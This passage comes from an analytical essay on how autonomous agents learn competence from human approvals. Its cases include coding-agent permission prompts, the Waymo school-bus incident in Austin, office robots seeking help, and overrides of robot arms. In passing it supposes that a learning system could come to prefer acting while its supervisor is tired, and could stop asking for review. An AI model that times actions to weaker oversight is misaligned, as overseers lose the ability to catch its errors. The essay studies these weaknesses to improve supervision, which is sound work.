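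Fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention. It probably helps more to ask people about things they can judge, and to prohibit the worst actions outright. For a delivery robot, the supervisor might approve a route instead of every turn. But a supervisor who approves the route in the morning can't foresee a van at the crosswalk at noon, so some hazards can only be judged one action at a time.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. If a learning system counted these standing permissions as approvals, it would record approval of commands that nobody had seen.

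People also give fewer explicit approvals as they gain experience with an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users grant it more autonomy. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anyone who wants to learn from experienced users therefore has to rely more on their overrides.

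### Testers with nothing to lose

A false approval rate of 86 percent is alarming, but the testers had little reason to be careful. They weren't working on their own code, a mistake wouldn't have affected them, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. Some may not have understood the commands, in which case looking harder wouldn't have helped them recognize a dangerous one. Anthropic's text describes the group as professional testers, while a chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes them as paid developers.

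Anthropic was also explaining its upcoming move to make auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, a decision the experiment supports. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but the company chose which commands to test and what to compare them with. In its earlier, more cautious post, Anthropic conceded that handing approval to the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully, since the check missed 17 percent of a small set of real overreaching actions.

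Research on automation bias gives another reason to expect professionals to do better. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found the bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Where experts doing realistic work did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature may come from participants who had no incentive to check.

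On this reading, 0.864 is near the top of the range. But the experts in those studies mostly judged one case at a time, and diagnosing a patient is unlike answering the fiftieth request of the afternoon when nearly all the others were harmless. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts also grow complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and a developer answering permission prompts is usually trying to get something else done.

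Higher stakes do not reliably make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly.

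These findings are self-reported, and some self-reported evidence points the other way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If they do, their f for obviously destructive commands is lower than their general inattention would suggest.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The users who approved actions manually had their own work at stake and still let harmful actions through. These data are only a partial check and can't be used to estimate f, because the sample contains only flagged sessions and people may choose different modes for different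 kinds of work.

A remote robot operator probably falls between the testers and the experts. Operators have training and answer to an employer, but they may be watching many machines at once, and the parcel isn't theirs. The 0.864 figure is therefore not a sound estimate for them, but they too can approve nearly everything in good faith while catching very little.

### Getting people to look first

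Researchers have tested several ways to make people think before they agree with a machine, such as having them decide before they see its answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of dogs and an AI tool that looked for 33 possible findings. Some saw the tool's output together with the image, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it.

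The radiologists who decided before seeing the tool's output agreed with it less often and took no longer over the task. They rarely changed their minds after seeing it. Seeing the output first had little influence on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal, which suggests that these experts relied on their own judgement in the most serious cases.

But the drop in agreement occurred whether the tool was right or wrong, so deciding first lowers h as well as f. An approval becomes more informative only if f falls by a larger proportion than h. If deciding first lowered h from 0.97 to 0.90 and f from 0.864 to 0.60, one approval would raise a 95 percent belief to 96.6 percent instead of 95.5, but the supervisor would now refuse one good action in ten.

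The method suits some robots better than it suits coding agents. A supervisor could look at the crosswalk and mark "go" or "wait" before the screen shows the robot's proposed action, but a developer can't easily guess which command an agent is about to propose.

Deciding first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people reason about a task before they can continue. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these features reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its recommendations did. The features were most helpful to people who already enjoy effortful thinking. There was also a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it.

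People are also poor judges of which feature helps them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Participants thought it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, though this reduced overreliance less. The experiment also shows why moving approval from commands to plans isn't enough, since people can also approve a plausible plan without checking it carefully.

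None of these experiments resembles a working day with hundreds of prompts. People may learn to click through a forcing question just as they learned to click through the original request. Designers would have to save such questions for the few actions that could do real damage.

Bengio and colleagues mention, among other proposals, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too heavily on an AI system. Anthropic's planted command was in effect a drill given once to each person. Repeating the drill with the same supervisor would give an estimate of that person's own f, and software could tell them at once when they had approved something dangerous, which they seldom learn from ordinary approvals. A robot company could do this with recorded footage of crossings that went wrong. Supervisors who expect drills will probably look more carefully, so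 the measured rate would hold only while the drills continued.

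## A wrong answer to a driverless car in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a supervisor gave a wrong answer to a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, and the taxi then drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, operated the taxi. Unlike the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, which never ran, this answer went to a real vehicle on a public road. The main public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

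At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the stop signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. After the Waymo car stopped, it sent a remote supervisor the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. The supervisor, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

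Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing traffic had prompted the car's question, but the NTSB's account gives no reason for the question.

### One question about two facts

The car sent a question about something in front of it rather than a request for permission to go, and its software determined what it did next. Still, a "no" works much like an approval, because it removes the reason for waiting. Since moving off was illegal, this answer counts as a false approval. One case isn't enough to estimate f, the rate at which false approvals occur, and Waymo hasn't published how many such questions its supervisors answer or how many they get wrong.

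The habit of clicking "allow" doesn't explain this error, because a supervisor who said yes to everything would have kept the car where it was. A habit of answering "no" might explain it if most of these questions concern harmless vehicles, but nobody has published how many do.

The question also combines two facts, so "no" is the right answer if the vehicle isn't a school bus, and also if it is a school bus with its signals off. That makes the answer ambiguous as data for improving the software's recognition of school buses. Two separate questions would fix this but would take a few more seconds in traffic. The NTSB doesn't say whether the supervisor could have answered "can't tell".

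A remote supervisor sees only what the car sends. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), that includes live video from the car's exterior cameras, which the supervisor can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it. But the 3D picture shows the car's interpretation of the street, so if the software has misread something, the supervisor may make the same mistake.

The supervisor also hasn't been following the scene before a request arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these supervisors, called Remote Assistance agents, answer requests as they come in rather than monitoring vehicles continuously. About 70 are on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and an exchange typically lasts a few seconds. The Spokesman-Review reported that a power outage in San Francisco caused a sudden spike in requests.

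### Why the supervisor was wrong

Nobody has publicly explained the error. As of September 2026, the NTSB had given no probable cause and hadn't said how long the supervisor took to answer or what was on the screen.

The first three vehicles passed between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly blocked the camera's view of the bus. The supervisor might also have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading, misread the question, or hurried. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it measures these supervisors on handling time as well as correctness. No public evidence favors any of these explanations over the others.

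*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a staff report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, raises the possibility that the supervisor had no US driver's licence or that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the main cause of the wrong answer. About half of Waymo's remote supervisors work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a bus is stopped with its stop arms out.

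It is also uncertain whether the answer caused the car to go. The NTSB reports that the car moved off after the "No", which suggests that it did. But Waymo's cars can resume driving without an answer, and in the months before, they had repeatedly driven past school buses after slowing or stopping.

### The recall and the violations after it

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report showed a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. NHTSA's Tanya Topka cited them when she asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused to suspend service.

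In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November.

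That fault can occur without anyone giving a wrong answer, and the recall report doesn't mention remote supervisors. The January incident therefore appears to be a different failure with the same result, unless the NTSB finds that the fix didn't eliminate the earlier fault.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district counted five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes another incident on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

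Most recently, NHTSA opened a second inquiry. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that the regulator was reviewing whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March. The inquiry isn't a finding that the fix failed, and it doesn't explain the supervisor's answer in January.

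### Could the car have rejected the answer?

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a supervisor's answer as advice that the car can use or reject. The car remains in control while it waits and, according to Waymo, rejects suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions. Waymo checks this in every software release. In one example, a car waited before following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

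All seven companies gave Markey's office similar assurances, and his staff report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on them. It does, but the car may have been able to reject an answer even though it didn't reject this one.

A suggested path is easier to check than a factual answer. The car can compare a path with the positions of everything its sensors detect, and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. On East Oltorf Street, the lane ahead may well have been clear, and if it was, a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The manoeuvre was illegal because of the bus's signals, and the supervisor had just told the car that there was no school bus with active signals.

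Waymo writes that its cars may ask for context even when they could proceed confidently, so the question doesn't prove that the car was unsure. If the car had detected the flashing lights, it should have been able to reject the answer. A designer could also let a "yes" hold the car by itself but let a "no" release it only if the car's own sensors agree. Some cars would then wait behind parked buses for no reason, but that seems a minor drawback.

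Before the incident, NHTSA had told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, and the criteria that the car or a remote supervisor uses to decide that the car may proceed. Waymo's reply was due on 20 January, eight days after the car passed the bus.

### Two positive labels for an illegal manoeuvre

Suppose a car like this one estimated its competence from its supervisors' answers and from whether it crashed. The table shows a hypothetical log of what a simple version of this system would record for the Austin incident. Waymo hasn't published its own log.

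| Item | What the system would record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the question | No school bus with active signals | A school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms |
| Action | Car proceeded | Car illegally passed the bus |
| Outcome | No collision | No collision, while children were boarding |
| Label from the supervisor | Positive | Wrong answer |
| Label from the outcome | Positive | Violation of Texas law |

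The supervisor was wrong and the outcome label tested only for a crash, so the agreement between these two sources is less reassuring than it would normally be. A system that relied on both labels would become more willing to drive past the next bus and might eventually stop asking the supervisor. The car was empty, so there was no test driver who could have braked and left an override in the log.

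Adding the behaviour of other drivers as a signal wouldn't have helped. Five other vehicles passed the same bus without crashing, so a system that learned from them would have recorded five more examples in favour of going.

The weakness of the crash label is easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal pass leads to a collision once in 1,000 times and a lawful one never does. If we are 95 percent confident that a given pass is lawful, then after seeing no collision our confidence should be

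0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 95.005 percent

That gain is about a hundredth of what an approval from the average tester in Anthropic's experiment added.

Crash-free passes aren't strong evidence of safety either, unless there are many of them. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations related to the software fault and no collisions. Even if each of those 12 passes had carried a 22 percent chance of a collision, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The real risk was probably far lower, but 12 passes are too few to show that.

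Waymo has much better evidence about its driving as a whole. Its letter reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles. But encounters with stopped school buses account for very little of that distance, so the cars could have this record and still handle them badly. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations may be ten times that of human drivers. Waymo said in December that its fix had made the cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. The later incidents make that claim harder to accept, though neither side has published enough data to settle it.

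Success therefore has to mean more than not crashing. Drivers must stop for a stopped school bus because a child may step out from in front of it, and a car that passes safely when no child does so hasn't shown what would happen if one did. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first investigation, listed no crashes or injuries, but the regulator treated the violation itself as a possible safety defect.

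Somebody has to notice the violation before the two positive labels can be corrected. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing their extended stop arms. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin for this reason, while those from Atlanta depend on bystanders happening to see a violation. In a city without such cameras, the same manoeuvre could stay in the log as a success.

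Waymo can also find violations itself. In its recall report, the company traced the software fault to an event in September 2025 that its own monitoring had detected and that led to no citation. Such a discovery helps a learning system only if someone corrects the label on the record of that event. Otherwise, the system continues to learn from the failure as a success.

### What Waymo does with the answers

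There is no public evidence that Waymo trains a competence model on its supervisors' answers. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that it logs every interaction and regularly audits the logs, and that software improvements have reduced requests per mile. It doesn't say whether the answers contributed to those improvements. *Fleet response* predicts that the cars will need less help as they improve, but doesn't explain how they learn.

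The letter is more specific about how supervisors are trained. They practise on simulations built from recorded events, and team leads review samples of their work. A supervisor who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain before handling live requests again. Waymo could also use the team leads' reviews as a source of corrected labels for the car.

Other companies are no clearer. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the driverless-truck company Aurora records its remote assistance sessions and reviews them to improve its product. That could mean training the truck's software on the supervisors' answers or redesigning a button.

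## Office robots whose helpers are absent or busy

Waymo and Aurora pay people to answer their vehicles' questions, but a robot in an office building usually has to rely on people with other work to do. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso's *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through a Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (2010) describes CoBot, an indoor robot at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people and asks them for help in return. If CoBot loses track of where it is, it can ask whoever works in the nearest office, but that person may be out, on the phone or tired of its questions.

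*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) presents a planning model that treats office workers as "observation providers", as does *Modeling humans as observation providers using POMDPs* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2011). An observation provider can tell the robot where it is but not which way to go, so the answers are statements of fact, like the Waymo supervisor's "No" about the school bus, rather than approvals. The planning model is still useful for approvals because it assigns a separate probability to a query going unanswered.

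### A model of the person behind the door

The robot knows which office each person works in and has three numbers for each of them. Availability is the probability that the person answers. Accuracy is the probability that an answer they give is correct. The third number measures the burden of asking, which includes the person's time and the interruption. Someone with an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9 answers 63 percent of queries correctly and 7 percent wrongly, and leaves 30 percent unanswered.

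If the robot knows how often each person answers, it can learn something from silence. Suppose it is equally likely to be outside either of two offices, whose occupants answer 70 and 40 percent of queries. If it asks and nobody replies, it is twice as likely to be outside the second office as the first, because queries go unanswered 60 percent of the time at the second and 30 percent at the first. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that the same person would respond the same way if asked again, so the robot has to do the best it can without an answer.

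Rosenthal and colleagues assume that a request bothers people only if they answer it. They note that this lets the robot take more chances on people who may be out. The assumption is reasonable when the office is empty, but a person who hears the robot and ignores it may still lose their train of thought. People who get too many requests may also stop answering, which would lower the availability the robot is trying to measure.

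### Learning who answers

The robot starts with a guess at each person's availability and accuracy. It updates availability after every query, but accuracy only when it gets an answer. It usually asks because it's lost, so it can't be sure who failed to answer. The learning algorithm therefore divides each silence among the possible offices. If the robot is 75 percent likely to be outside office A and 25 percent likely to be outside office B, three quarters of the silence counts against A's occupant.

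Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the estimates may never reach the true values. If one person always answers and another never does, some of the second person's failures to answer count against the first.

A helper's accuracy is even harder to estimate, because the robot doesn't know the right answer and can only compare what it's told with what it already believed. Suppose the robot is outside office B but is 90 percent sure that it's outside A, and B's occupant tells it the correct location. The update then mostly lowers the accuracy score of A's occupant, who never heard the question.

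Rosenthal and colleagues tested the algorithm in a small simulation. On each run, the robot made a move that took it to one office three times in four and to another the rest of the time. It could then ask the occupant where it was, losing 1 point if the occupant answered. Next it chose a turn, which earned 10 points if right and lost 10 if wrong. In one test, the occupants were available 70 and 40 percent of the time, and after 5,000 runs the robot's estimates were 67 and 41 percent. It recalculated its plan only 20 to 30 times, while earlier methods needed to do so thousands of times or more on problems of similar size.

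However, learning lowered the robot's score. The learning robot averaged 3.021 points per run over 10,000 runs, because it sometimes tried random actions to gather data. A robot that knew the occupants' availability and accuracy from the start averaged 5.577, and one that never asked and always chose the likelier office would average 5. The learning robot also needed 1,000 to 2,000 runs for its estimates to settle. At ten runs per working day, that is at least five months, long enough for people to change offices or habits.

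For a more realistic case, Rosenthal and colleagues collected availability data from 78 offices in their building and planned a trip through a section with 37 of them. The planner chose a longer route that passed more people who were likely to answer. The researchers infer that such routes lead to more successful trips, but the test only produced a route and did not count how many trips succeeded.

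A longer route is no use if the robot needs help at a particular place, such as an elevator whose buttons it can't press. Rosenthal and Veloso, in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, argue that if nobody is there, the robot should consider going to an office and bringing someone back. The planner has to weigh how long the robot would wait against the time and trouble of taking someone away from their desk.

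### Eighty unanswered requests

A robot that learns from approvals also needs CoBot's availability number when some approvals are missing. The delivery robot from the earlier example asks permission to cross 100 times in quiet hours and 100 times in the rush hour. The supervisor is always right when they answer, but they answer only 90 percent of requests in quiet hours and 30 percent in the rush hour. The table shows the expected numbers.

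| | Quiet hours | Rush hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Crossings that would succeed | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| Approvals | 85.5 | 18 | 103.5 |
| Refusals | 4.5 | 12 | 16.5 |
| No answer | 10 | 70 | 80 |

As before, the true success rate is 77.5 percent, and counting only the answers gives an estimate of about 86 percent. The estimate rises to 183.5 out of 200, or about 92 percent, if the robot's software treats silence as approval, and drops to about 52 percent if it treats silence as refusal. The robot and the supervisor are the same in all three cases, so the 40-point spread comes entirely from how a programmer chose to count silence.

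Collecting more data doesn't fix this. With 120 answers, the estimate of 86 percent has the usual margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the true rate lies just outside that range. With 12,000 answers, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points and the robot becomes more confident, but the estimate is still 86 percent because the rush hour still supplies half of the requests and only a quarter of the answers.

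The robot can correct the estimate if it knows how often the supervisor answers at each time of day. It counts each quiet-hour answer as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, requests, and each rush-hour answer as 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The weighted approvals come to 95 + 60 = 155, which gives the true rate of 77.5 percent.

But Rosenthal and colleagues give each person a single availability for all hours. For this supervisor it would be 0.6, and dividing all 103.5 approvals by 0.6 brings the estimate back to 86 percent. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues come closer to what the robot needs in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*. They use data from an online user study to model people's willingness to help an office robot, separating the effects of the person from those of the circumstances.

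Correcting by time of day works only if the unanswered requests within each period resemble the answered ones. Suppose half of the rush-hour requests come from clear crosswalks, where s = 0.9, and half from crowded ones, where s = 0.3. The average is still 0.6. The supervisor can judge a clear crosswalk quickly and answers 25 of those 50 requests, but answers only 5 of the 50 from crowded ones. Approvals then make up 80 percent of the rush-hour answers, and weighting by time of day gives an overall estimate of 87.5 percent, which is 10 points too high. To correct for this, the robot would also have to record how crowded each crosswalk was.

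If nobody knows why the answers are missing, the log shows only that the success rate is between 52 percent (if every unanswered crossing would have failed) and 92 percent (if every one would have succeeded). The range is 40 points wide because 40 percent of the requests went unanswered. More requests would not narrow it unless a higher share were answered or the unanswered crossings could be checked some other way.

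### Asking at a better moment

A robot can get more answers by asking when people are free. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018), 42 people built wooden structures to order, with breaks in between, while a robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structures. It waited up to two minutes for each person to respond, and they were free to ignore it.

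The robot timed its requests in one of three ways, with 14 people in each group. It asked at random times, when software judged from the robot's camera and other onboard sensors that the person was free, or when a hidden human watching the camera feed gave a signal.

| | Random timing | Timing by software | Timing by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests made while the person was building | 41% | 32% | 4% |
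| Requests ignored per person (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait before the person began to help, if asked while building (median) | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Rating of the robot's timing and consideration, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Compared with random timing, human timing clearly reduced both ignored requests and the wait. The software didn't significantly reduce ignored requests, and its effect on the wait fell just short of statistical significance. Participants completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups. When they were busy, they put off helping the robot, so bad timing hindered the robot more than it hindered them.

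People also disagree about what counts as a good moment to interrupt. Two people with the same instructions took turns giving the hidden signal. One never interrupted anybody in the middle of a build, while the other liked to send the robot in just as the person was finishing, sometimes too early. Participants ignored the robot's requests more often when the second person sent it.

In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 students walk to a workstation while remembering ten words. On the way, a robot asked where they were going so that it could fetch the right pen. It made no significant difference whether the robot asked at the start or halfway. The questions barely affected how many words the students remembered, but they rated the robot as less helpful when it asked. They found the open question "What station are you going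 to?" more distracting than no question, but this wasn't true of the yes-or-no questions.

The two experiments are compatible. Mannem and colleagues compared two moments in a short walk, and the students had to remember the words at both. Banerjee and colleagues compared people at work with people on a couch. The exchange with the walking students also took only about five seconds, while Banerjee's participants had to stop and build something.

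Neither experiment shows whether busy people give worse answers. Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure how accurately participants built the robot's structures, and Mannem's robot, which a person was secretly steering, brought the right pen whatever the student said. The evidence that timing matters covers only whether and how soon people respond, so any effect on accuracy is still a guess.

Better timing can also make the missing-answer problem worse. If the delivery robot learns to ask only in quiet hours, its supervisor may answer every request and approve 95 percent of them, but the log won't contain any rush-hour crossings. The robot's timing now biases the log, as the busy supervisor's missed requests did before. This bias is easier to correct, because the robot can record when it held back and treat its competence at those times as unknown. It could also gather some of the missing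 data by sometimes asking at a bad moment on purpose, though this would annoy people.

### Several supervisors, each with good and bad hours

A robot with more than one supervisor can also choose whom to ask. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) presents a system that learns what each supervisor is good at and assigns the robot's failures accordingly.

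For each supervisor, the system keeps a lower and an upper bound on three abilities: physical, cognitive and responsiveness. The bounds start at 0 and 1 and narrow with experience. A failure that requires less than the lower bound scores 1, one that requires more than the upper bound scores 0, and the score falls linearly in between. If a supervisor's cognitive bounds are 0.2 and 0.8, a failure that requires 0.5 scores 0.5. The system combines these scores with the supervisor's past speed, the urgency of the failure and the share of the repair time that the supervisor has already put in, then picks the supervisor with the highest result.

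Genua and colleagues tested this on 20 people working in pairs with a nursing robot that collected medicines from shelves. One person worked remotely from a screen and the other stood near the robot with an augmented-reality headset. Both solved Sudoku puzzles until the robot needed help. Only the person on site could fix some of the staged failures, such as an object too big for the gripper.

The system raised the share of failures that the pair resolved in time from 69 percent under random assignment to 85 percent. It also cut the robot's total wait for fixes from 313 to 258 seconds, while people solved Sudokus at the same rate. Random assignment is a weak baseline, since it sometimes gives the remote person a failure that only someone on site can fix, but the gain is large.

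The remote supervisors' success rate rose from 40.5 to 55 percent, probably because the system sent them failures they could handle, not because they became more skilled. Their success rate depends on which failures they get, just as a robot's approval rate depends on which requests people answer. Genua and colleagues limited this problem by giving failures to the two people in turn for the first 20 minutes, so that the system had results from each of them on a mixture of failures.

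"Success" in this study means that the supervisor resolved the failure within a time limit, which is shorter for urgent failures. That suits a robot stuck in front of a shelf, where a fix either works or doesn't. It would be a bad rule for permission requests, because someone who clicks "approve" without looking always meets the time limit. The system would rate that supervisor as highly responsive and send them the urgent cases. Genua and colleagues also say that their model of human ability leaves out fatigue, so a supervisor's bounds would be slow to reflect a drop in performance when they are tired.

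Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, addresses that last problem with a contextual competence-aware system, which extends the CAS to several supervisors who differ and whose states change partly by chance. The robot's competence can then depend on who is supervising and what state that person is in, as well as on the situation and the action. Basich shows that the CAS's theoretical guarantees still hold for the new model, which can also represent cases the old one can't.

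If the alert supervisor and the tired one in the overtaking example are the same person at different hours, a plain CAS blends the two override rates into one that fits neither state. A contextual system could keep the two rates separate.

But separate records don't make the tired supervisor's record more accurate. If the contextual system keeps the least-cost definition of competence, live supervision still appears to have a lower cost when the supervisor is tired. A car that could choose when to overtake would then prefer to do it at those times. To avoid this, the designers would need a measure of failures that doesn't come from the supervisor.

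The robot also has to know or infer what state its supervisor is in. A drop in overrides isn't enough evidence, because overrides also become rarer when the car improves. Hours on shift, the number of requests already handled or the direction of the supervisor's gaze would be better evidence, if someone has checked how well they predict missed failures. Office robots have less evidence, since a closed door could mean that the person is out or concentrating.

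### Feedback on what the robot is about to do

A CAS normally attaches each response to what the robot is doing at that moment, but people often respond to what they expect it to do next. Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a crosswalk while the light is red, and the supervisor stops it ten metres before the kerb because they think it is going to cross. The software records an override for driving along an empty sidewalk, which the supervisor had no objection to.

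Basich's dissertation calls this proactive feedback and extends the learning model to responses that depend on what the person infers about the robot's near future. *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) deals with the same kind of signal. These responses are hard to interpret because they depend on the supervisor's prediction and their opinion of it, neither of which the robot can see. If the robot had planned to wait at the kerb all along, the override contains useful information about crossing on red, but it isn't evidence that the robot would have made a mistake. To use the override correctly, the robot needs a good idea of what the supervisor thought it would do.

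Designers can make feedback easier to give by having the robot show its intentions. *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020) reports an experiment in which people gave feedback to a robot that chose things by pointing at them. When the robot moved mechanically, people typically began to respond halfway through the pointing. When it looked at its choice first, they began during the look, before the arm moved. A learning system that assumed feedback always follows the action would have misread the early responses.

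In the same experiment, the way the robot moved also affected feedback. When it moved uncertainly, people gave negative feedback even if the action was right, although less than if it was wrong. A hesitant robot could therefore underestimate its success rate even when its supervisors know which actions are correct.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more explicit way to show what the robot is about to do. The supervisor wears a headset that draws the robot arm's planned path over the real workspace. The preview covers the next 30 movements, or 1.5 seconds, and refreshes every half second. If the path looks wrong, the supervisor squeezes a trigger and steers the arm by hand, while the headset keeps showing what the robot would have done. The supervisor lets go when the displayed path looks right again.

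This setup removes most of the guesswork about what the person objected to. The software pairs each rejected plan with the movements that followed from the same position, and trains the robot to prefer those movements. On four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, the average success rate with one type of policy was 70.3 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for an established method in which people step in without a preview. With a second type, it was 76.9 percent, compared with 57.8 percent. Jiang and colleagues also changed the training method, so these gains don't all come from showing people the plan.

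Jiang's robot learns how to move rather than where it may work alone, but a CAS could use the same display to find out which planned action prompted an override. The labels could still be wrong, because the software treats every plan displayed during a takeover as rejected, except the last one before the supervisor lets go. If a supervisor sees a good plan but wants to finish the movement first, the software will record that plan as a mistake. A 1.5-second preview also leaves little time to notice a problem and react, and a car approaching a crosswalk would need a much longer one.

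## When supervisors of robot arms step in

A supervisor who can see exactly what a robot arm is about to do still has to decide whether to stop it. That decision depends partly on how likely the arm is to fail, but also on what the supervisor has seen it do before, how much damage a failure would cause and how hard it is to take over. Supervisors can therefore override two equally skilled robots at very different rates.

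### Bottles first, wine glass last

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people cleared a table with a robot arm. The table held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and pick up the object themselves. The pair scored points based on the result.

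| Object | Arm succeeds | Arm fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

There is no penalty if the arm fails to take a bottle, but letting it take the glass is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than three times in four.

Chen and colleagues model the person's trust in the arm as a number from 1 to 7 that the arm can't observe. Trust changes after each object, depending on the object, the outcome and the previous level of trust. They estimated these changes from the ratings of 222 people who watched videos of the arm online and reported their trust after every object. Trust rose when the arm succeeded and fell when it failed, and a failure lowered trust more when trust was high. When people stepped in, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly.

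A second part of the model connects trust to overrides. Trust determines b, the person's belief that the arm will succeed with a particular object. The probability that the person lets the arm continue is then

P(let it continue) = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

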